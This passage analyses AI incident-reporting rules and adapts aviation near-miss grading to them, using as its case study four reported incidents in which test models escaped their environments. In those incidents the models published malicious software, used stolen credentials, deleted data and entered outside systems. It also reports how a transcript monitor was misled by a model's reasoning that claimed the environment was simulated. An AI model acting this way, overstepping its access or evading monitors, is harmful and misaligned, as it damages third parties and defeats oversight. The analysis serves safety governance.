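| Must harm have happened? | Incident: yes. Hazard: no | Yes, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Yes, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Yes, except for some deception by a model | Same as California |
| Does closeness to harm count? | No, harm need only be plausible | No | No | Not directly, but deception must show increased risk | Same as California |
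| Who must report? | Nobody | The provider | The provider | The frontier developer | The frontier developer |
| To whom? | – | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast? | – | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
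| Must an independent body investigate? | No | No, the provider investigates | No | No, but the state office must review the report | No, but the state office must review the report |
| Applies from | May 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in both states must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

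An independent body must investigate an aviation accident, but no such requirement applies to any of these categories. The state offices must review developers' reports, but they could do so without examining a model or interviewing anyone. The reports are exempt from public records laws. California will produce anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but both must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. A rival developer with the same weakness in its controls may therefore never learn enough to fix it.

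China has required generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government since 2023. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists an Illinois law that starts in 2027.

### A model that escapes its test environment

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

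An escape like this would be hard to fit into California's definition. If nobody is injured and the damage is far below $1 billion, only the fourth kind of incident could apply, and it requires deception. A model that finds an open connection to the internet and uses it has not necessarily deceived anyone. A developer with weak controls could therefore have less to report than one whose model had to use deception to get past them.

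If engineers noticed the escaped model just before it entered another company's network, the OECD would class the event as a hazard, since harm was plausible. It would probably not be a serious incident in the EU, because none of the listed harms had happened. In California and New York, the classification would again depend on whether deception was involved. An assessment under ICAO's approach would start from the harm that could have followed and the defences that remained.

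Regulators can still ask about events outside these definitions, but only if they hear about them. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Four stages from hazard to harm

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give near-misses a category of their own. They divide the path to harm into four stages:

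| Stage | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Conditions or capabilities that enable a system to cause harm | A model has a dangerous capability |
| Situation | A hazard in an environment where it could cause harm | The developer releases that model to the public |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances beyond the system's control | A model makes a political deepfake, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads |
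| Harm event | An event in which the system caused harm | A model creates a cyberweapon, and attackers use it |

Wei and Heim count only near misses and harm events as incidents. They call hazards and situations "issues", because nothing has happened yet. The OECD's single term "hazard" can cover hazards, situations and near misses. The distinction between issues and incidents matters in practice because people find them differently. Testers can discover a dangerous capability before release, but a near miss comes to light only after the system has interacted with the world.

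Wei and Heim do not grade near misses any further. A deepfake is a near miss whether a platform removes it after one view or seconds before a television channel broadcasts it. In aviation, the first case would probably be an incident and the second a serious incident.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim also reviewed how nine American industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose these from 22 candidates because the industries' reporting systems were well documented and accepted reports from more than one kind of person or organisation.

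Wei and Heim conclude that near-misses are valuable mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study they cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near-misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, a figure that resembles Heinrich's disputed ratio for workplace accidents. For AI, they say only that near-misses may be similarly useful if they are similarly common.

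Wei and Heim suggest that governments and industry bodies consider letting employees, users and outsiders report AI near-misses, either through a separate system or alongside harmful events. Such reporting is usually voluntary, though it could be compulsory. They find wide agreement that people who report their own near-misses should not be punished, since no harm was done. They also want clear definitions and enough detail in each report for others to learn from it.

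California and New York have no such channel. Members of the public can report events to the state offices, but the form is for critical safety incidents, so it has the same gaps as the developers' duty to report. Developers also report to a government that can fine them for breaking the law. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because the threat of penalties discourages voluntary reports.

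Aviation's best-known reporting scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which American aviation staff report to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When American railways tried a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

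Compulsory reporting does not rely on companies volunteering, but they may exploit gaps in the definition of what they must report. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their data-breach reporting rules. Companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had taken both the data and the key to decrypt it. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. AI developers could similarly exploit California's exception for tests designed to provoke deception, since they design the tests themselves.

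### Databases built from news reports

With so few official reports available, researchers rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database consists largely of news reports, which members of the public submit and editors filter. The OECD's automated monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If they label the articles about one event differently, the event gets the most common label, so journalists' descriptions can determine whether it counts as an incident or a hazard.

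These databases can include near-misses, and the OECD's hazard category is partly meant to cover them. But journalists seldom hear of an event that hurt nobody, especially if it happened inside a company. The nurse who caught the tenfold dose would probably report it to a supervisor rather than a newspaper. Mengesha and colleagues find that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only some incidents and hazards.

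Even for harmful events, the number of entries is a poor measure of danger. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count can rise because people report more events, because more people use AI, or because each use has become more harmful. Their framework tries to separate these causes. Analysts first define a precise question, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate how harm and exposure changed between two periods, and put the result into one of five categories:

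| Category | What changed |
|---|---|
| Escalating | Harm per use rose, and exposure rose or stayed level |
| Mitigating | Exposure rose, but harm per use fell or stayed level |
| Concentrating | Exposure fell, but harm per use rose or stayed level |
| Receding | Harm per use fell, and exposure fell or stayed level |
| Unclassifiable | The evidence is too weak to tell |

Their main example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They wanted to count the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. When they estimated how many cases each entry described, the total rose from two to at least 10,014. Almost all the increase came from two entries that summarised many cases, one based on OpenAI's own figures about its users.

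They then estimated the totals from the number of weekly ChatGPT users, the share of those users in the United States, ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, and OpenAI's published percentages for how often users raise these subjects and how well its models respond. Conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a harmful response therefore fell from about 60 per cent to a third. The framework's category for this pattern is "mitigating", which had a probability of 59 per cent once they allowed for uncertainty.

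The totals are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and other companies' products may respond quite differently. The share of harmful responses came from OpenAI's results on especially challenging conversations, so it may be too high for ordinary ones. The downward trend is more believable than either total, provided these errors were about the same in both years.

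The framework measures trends in harm, so it cannot show how close any single event came to causing harm. It also works poorly for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and found both unclassifiable.

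## Grading AI near-misses on the aviation model

In 2023 Kris Shrishak, who works on technology policy at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI companies report near-misses as aviation staff do. If companies shared how they had prevented a serious incident, others could learn from it before anyone was hurt. Shrishak wanted reporting to be voluntary, confidential and free of punishment, with incentives to take part for both developers and the businesses that use their systems.

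Other writers have since proposed borrowing more from aviation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Chatzipanagiotis argues that the European Union should separate the AI Act's incident reports from liability and set up independent investigation authorities. *Beyond Training* adds that when the same organisations play several roles, operators tend to suppress reports or officials politicise them.

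*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for counting near-misses as incidents, as other dangerous industries do. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear utility notified its regulator because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. The National Institutes of Health count any escape of an organism from containment as an incident, even if nobody came close to falling ill. These rules are easier to apply than ICAO's test because one failed barrier is enough to count as an incident, but they don't show how close an event came to disaster.

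Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, go further towards grading by proposing eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, an alert to other countries or neither. The last criterion is whether a near-miss revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries. When they tried the criteria on ten events, five needed a response, two needed an alert and three needed neither. One alert concerned a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. The actual harm rated 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, but the potential harm rated 4 to 5.

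No country has a law that grades AI near-misses the way aviation does. Gomez and colleagues find that no binding AI framework requires near-miss reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no widely adopted system for detecting AI near-misses.

Grading these events as aviation does would rest on five premises:

1. An event has a clear beginning and end, as a flight does.
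2. The accidents it could have become form a known list.
3. The barriers against those accidents are known and fail largely independently.
4. Assessors can judge from records which barriers remained.
5. Someone independent can see those records.

### The four Anthropic incidents

Anthropic tests its Claude models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing them. In one kind of exercise, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a mock computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which models doing these exercises had entered real organisations' systems.

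An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look.

Anthropic started searching its records after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and described three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic describes all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026):

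| Model | What happened | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. | PyPI removed the software within an hour. The session later timed out while the model was preparing another attempt. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. | In that run, the company's system stopped responding. |
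| An unreleased research model | Its target shut down on schedule. The model searched for it and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. | It recognised the name of a real company and stopped. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command failed. It then entered an outside organisation's system, changed settings and read one person's personal information. | It used up its allowance of text. |

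The actual harm was limited. Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems that installed the malicious software belonged to security companies that check new packages. But Mythos 5 could have damaged the database it entered, and Opus 4.7 could have deleted far more than it did.

News-based databases miss events like these. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

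### Where an event begins and ends

Sidhu and colleagues list the boundaries of an AI incident as an unsolved problem. It is unclear whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs, or when one model harms people in many places. Anthropic counts the four Opus 4.7 runs as one incident because they hit the same company. If four flights made the same mistake at the same airport, aviation authorities would normally record four occurrences. Anthropic's total could therefore be four or seven, depending on whether the runs count as one incident or four.

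Some harms are ongoing and have no distinct beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 of the people who use ChatGPT each week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An incident rule would either be triggered permanently by this harm or miss it. They suggest monitoring such harms as banks monitor fraud, by setting a normal level and acting when the harm rises above it.

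An AI agent's run, however, is fairly comparable to a flight. Each of Anthropic's runs began when the model received its task and ended when the session closed, after roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the model left something behind, such as malicious software or altered settings, the period would have to be longer. It could end once someone had removed these, much as an unmanned aircraft's flight ends only when its engine is off.

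Aviation-style grading suits runs by AI agents, but not harm that builds up across millions of conversations. Tracking such harm requires a measure of trends, such as the one by Mengesha and colleagues.

### Which accidents were possible

The European Commission could group aviation's possible accidents into ten types because aircraft do a limited range of things. People use general-purpose AI models for almost anything, so a complete list of possible accidents would be much longer and soon out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if a list were based on the technology in use before the transformer, the design behind modern language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

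Existing severity scales also have gaps. Gomez and colleagues tested theirs on sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The case did not reach the fourth of five levels in any category of harm, although regulators treated it as severe. The scale did not describe distress or lost dignity well and had no way to combine moderate harm in several categories.

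An incomplete list can still be useful. The European list has no suitable category for an airliner that nearly lands on an occupied taxiway, but assessors can use it for most other events. For AI agents with access to computer networks, a short list could cover stolen data, destroyed data, disruption to essential services, the spread of malicious software and loss of control over the model. Assessors would find out what was missing if they regularly reviewed the events they had put under "other".

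### Barriers that fail together

The assumption that barriers are independent is the weakest of the technical premises. Anthropic's tests should have had several barriers: an isolated environment, clear instructions, the model's own judgement and monitoring. In these incidents, the environment was not isolated, but the models were told in their instructions that it was. This gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, so the mistake that opened the connection also weakened the models' judgement as a barrier.

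A model's mistake can spread to its monitor too. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reviews transcripts would have detected the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

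Copies of a model can also share a weakness. All four Opus 4.7 runs mistook the same real company for the fictional one, so having a second copy check the first might not have helped much.

Aviation has the same problem on a smaller scale, and an assessor who knows that two warnings rely on the same transponder can count them as one barrier. AI developers can test for shared weaknesses more easily than airlines can, as Anthropic did when it removed the model's reasoning and ran the monitor again. Grading can therefore work without independent barriers if somebody tests which ones fail together, but adding up fixed points for each barrier would be misleading.

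### Judging barriers from transcripts

In one respect, investigators have better evidence about AI agents than about pilots. A transcript contains every action the model took and the reasoning it wrote, whereas the NTSB had no cockpit recording of the near collision at Austin.

But a model's statements are not always a reliable guide to why it acts. In July, Anthropic concluded from the transcripts that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too heavily on the models' statements.

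One reason was an experiment with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged this for only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

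Records help only if someone checks them. Anthropic did not find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. People are less likely to report an event that caused no visible harm. Models might also hide evidence in future, a risk that METR's *Updates* describes in an October entry. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

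AI investigators can partly make up for these problems by rerunning an event repeatedly, which aviation investigators cannot do with the same crew in the same emergency. The unreleased research model stopped when it recognised a real company, which looked like good judgement. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the attempts.

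These replays are imperfect because Anthropic had to simulate the responses from outside systems, and because the model might have stopped after more than ten actions. But they give assessors some evidence about a barrier they would otherwise have to guess at. I think the premise holds for what a model did and for the barriers outside it, but only partly for the model's own judgement.

### Who can see the records

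Almost everything the public knows about the four incidents comes from Anthropic. SecurityWeek's coverage and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* retell the company's account, so neither independently confirms it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the nearest thing to an outside investigator. According to The Decoder, it called on companies in July to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation in depth. Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR's researchers can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

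METR had less time at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. According to its statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three researchers worked at the company's offices over six days and focused on events from one week in July. OpenAI's own investigation and earlier incidents during training were outside their remit.

Companies can also limit what outsiders publish. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of a different subject, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it redacted nothing.

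Voluntary access is much better than none, and METR can tell readers when a redaction affects its conclusions. Governments can also discover incidents in their own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. But a company that dislikes an investigator's questions can decline the next investigation, while an airline cannot refuse a state authority, so the premise does not currently hold. A law could fix this by giving an independent body the right to obtain transcripts and question staff, which would require no advance in AI research.

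### Applying ICAO's test to the incidents

To apply ICAO's test, assessors first have to decide what counts as an accident. If entering a real organisation's system without permission is enough, all four events were accidents, not near-misses. A higher threshold is closer to ICAO's approach, which excludes minor damage to an aircraft. Below, "accident" means serious harm to a person, or serious and lasting damage to an outside organisation.

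Assessors then ask whether such an accident was credible, and which defences remained after they set aside the ones that had failed:

| Model | Credible accident | What remained | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Serious damage to the security company's data | The time limit, and the model's focus on its task | Serious incident |
| Opus 4.7 | Loss or exposure of most of the company's user data | No clear defence | Serious incident |
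| Research model | Serious damage to the organisation it had entered | The model's own judgement, which was unreliable | Serious incident |
| Opus 4.6 | Serious damage to the organisation it had entered | The limit on text | Serious incident |

The limits on time and text ended two of the runs, but they are weak defences because they would have done so whether or not the model was about to cause damage. It is also unclear why the system that Opus 4.7 was attacking stopped responding. The company may have noticed the attack and cut the connection, which would count as a defence, or the system may have crashed, which would count as luck or possibly further harm.

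Two careful assessors could grade the Mythos 5 event differently. One might consider the malicious software the main danger. The model had given it a name mentioned only in the fictional company's instructions, so few real people had reason to install it, and PyPI removed it quickly. This assessor would conclude that the defences worked and that the event was an ordinary incident.

The other assessor might focus on the security company's database. Once the model had the credentials, removing the software from PyPI could not keep it out. I find this argument more convincing, because the model had entered the database and little remained to prevent serious damage.

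Neither assessor should count safeguards that were switched off. Anthropic found that the filters it uses on some of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but it runs these tests without the filters. With the filters on, the models would probably have caused only ordinary incidents.

The test measures how close an event came to an accident, not how badly the model behaved. Anthropic is least worried about the Opus 4.6 incident, partly because the model tried to abandon the task eight times. That is a good reason to worry less about the model, but its attempts didn't make the outside organisation any safer, because the command to stop didn't work.

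### An ERCS-style score

The scoring below is this reference's own illustration, and no authority grades AI events this way. It keeps the letters, weights and values of the European Risk Classification Scheme but replaces the aviation barriers with rough AI equivalents. It omits the low-energy barrier, which has no obvious equivalent.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Isolation of the test environment | 5 |
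| 2. Planning of the test, including the choice of fictional names | 2 |
| 3. Instructions and permissions | 3 |
| 4. The model's recognition of the danger, and its decision to stop | 2 |
| 5. Monitoring systems, and action on their warnings | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery, such as removing software after its release | 1 |
| 7. Other protections, and luck | 1 |

Assessors calculate the score as they would in the European scheme. Here are four ways to score the Mythos 5 incident:

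| Assessor's reasoning | Score | Value | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI's security system stopped the spread, and nobody could have died | E3 | 1 | Green |
| PyPI acted only after real systems had installed the software, so this was a late recovery, and nobody could have died | E1 | 100 | Yellow |
| The break-in at the security company was itself the accident, and nobody could have died | E0 | 1,000 | Yellow |
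| It was a late recovery, and a hospital could have installed the software, with several deaths | M1 | 10,000 | Red |

The first two assessors agree on every fact and differ only on whether PyPI's action was a warning system that worked or a late recovery. That difference changes the value by a factor of 100. If it was a warning system that worked, the total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which gives a 3. If it was a late recovery, the total is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives a 1.

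The fourth assessor's score is the hardest to defend, because a hospital had little reason to install an unknown package with that name. But it cannot be ruled out, since the model had no control over who installed the package. Across the four readings, the value varies by a factor of 10,000 and the colour ranges from green to red. ICAO's test, by contrast, has only two possible answers, and assessors can see that they disagree about which accident to consider.

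### A harmless event with many barriers left

Anthropic later built simulated versions of these tests, in which the models could reach only imitation websites and companies. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as publishing malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of runs. The newer models did so less often, Opus 5 in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

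Nobody outside Anthropic was harmed, and nobody could have been as long as the environment remained isolated. Under ICAO's test, each run would be at most an ordinary incident. In the illustrative scoring, isolation adds 5 points because it stopped the accident. The instructions and the model's judgement failed, and the testers deliberately set an impossible task, so those barriers add nothing. If working monitors, a chance of late recovery and other protections remained behind the isolation, they add another 5 points, and the total of 10 gives a score of E5, with a value of 0.01.

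An assessor who doubted that the monitors would work could leave out their 3 points. The total would fall to 7 and the score would become E4, with a value of 0.1. Both scores are green, so the disagreement would make no practical difference.

A developer should still take an event with a low score seriously. Mythos 5 behaved much as it had in the real incident in 82 per cent of simulation runs, which would give a developer good reason to delay a release. The rate is probably higher than it would be in normal use, because Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Developers should use the closeness score to decide how urgently to investigate an event, and a separate assessment to decide whether the model is safe to use.

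### Which parts of the method suit AI

Recording the outcome and the potential harm separately would work well for AI. In July, Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious impact, because it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. These two judgments are compatible, but ranking both events on a single scale of seriousness would preserve only one of them.

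The rule of counting only the barriers that remained is also easy to adopt because it requires no numbers. It prevents developers from playing down an event by listing safeguards that had failed or were switched off. They would have to say which safeguard worked and what would have happened without it.

Assessors could also state how sure they are. Eurocontrol's reliability factor shows how much of the evidence investigators had, and Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification of AI incidents that labels each cause as "known" or "potential". For AI agents, an assessor could say which barriers had been tested by replaying the event and which were only assumed to work. This would have been useful for the research model, whose decision to stop looked much more dependable before Anthropic replayed the event.

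Finally, lawmakers could attach a duty to a category, as ICAO does. For example, they could require an independent investigation whenever a model enters an outside system without permission and few defences remain against serious harm. People would argue about borderline cases, as they do in aviation. A developer would at least have to report an event like the Opus 4.6 incident, even if nobody had been hurt and the model had deceived no one.

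The numerical weights are much harder to justify. Anthropic tested its programming tool's safeguard for blocking dangerous actions, and found that it would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. No single weight for "monitoring" could fit all three models, and a new model could change the figures again. Europe's aviation weights also lack published evidence, but cockpit warnings change more slowly than AI models.

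Severity weights can also add little when nearly all events are minor. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes an attempt to weight autonomous-vehicle incidents by severity. Because 96 per cent of the incidents were in the two mildest categories, the weights did little to distinguish one period from another.

Bands of possible deaths suit only some AI systems. They would make sense for a self-driving bus, but almost every computer break-in would get an E, whether it exposed one person's address or the medical records of a whole country. Financial regulation offers a better starting point. According to Gomez and colleagues, the European Union's rules for computer failures at financial firms use thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. Regulators could set similar thresholds for break-ins by AI agents, but they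 would need different ones for psychological harm or help with weapons. They have no evidence yet for how to compare these harms on one scale.
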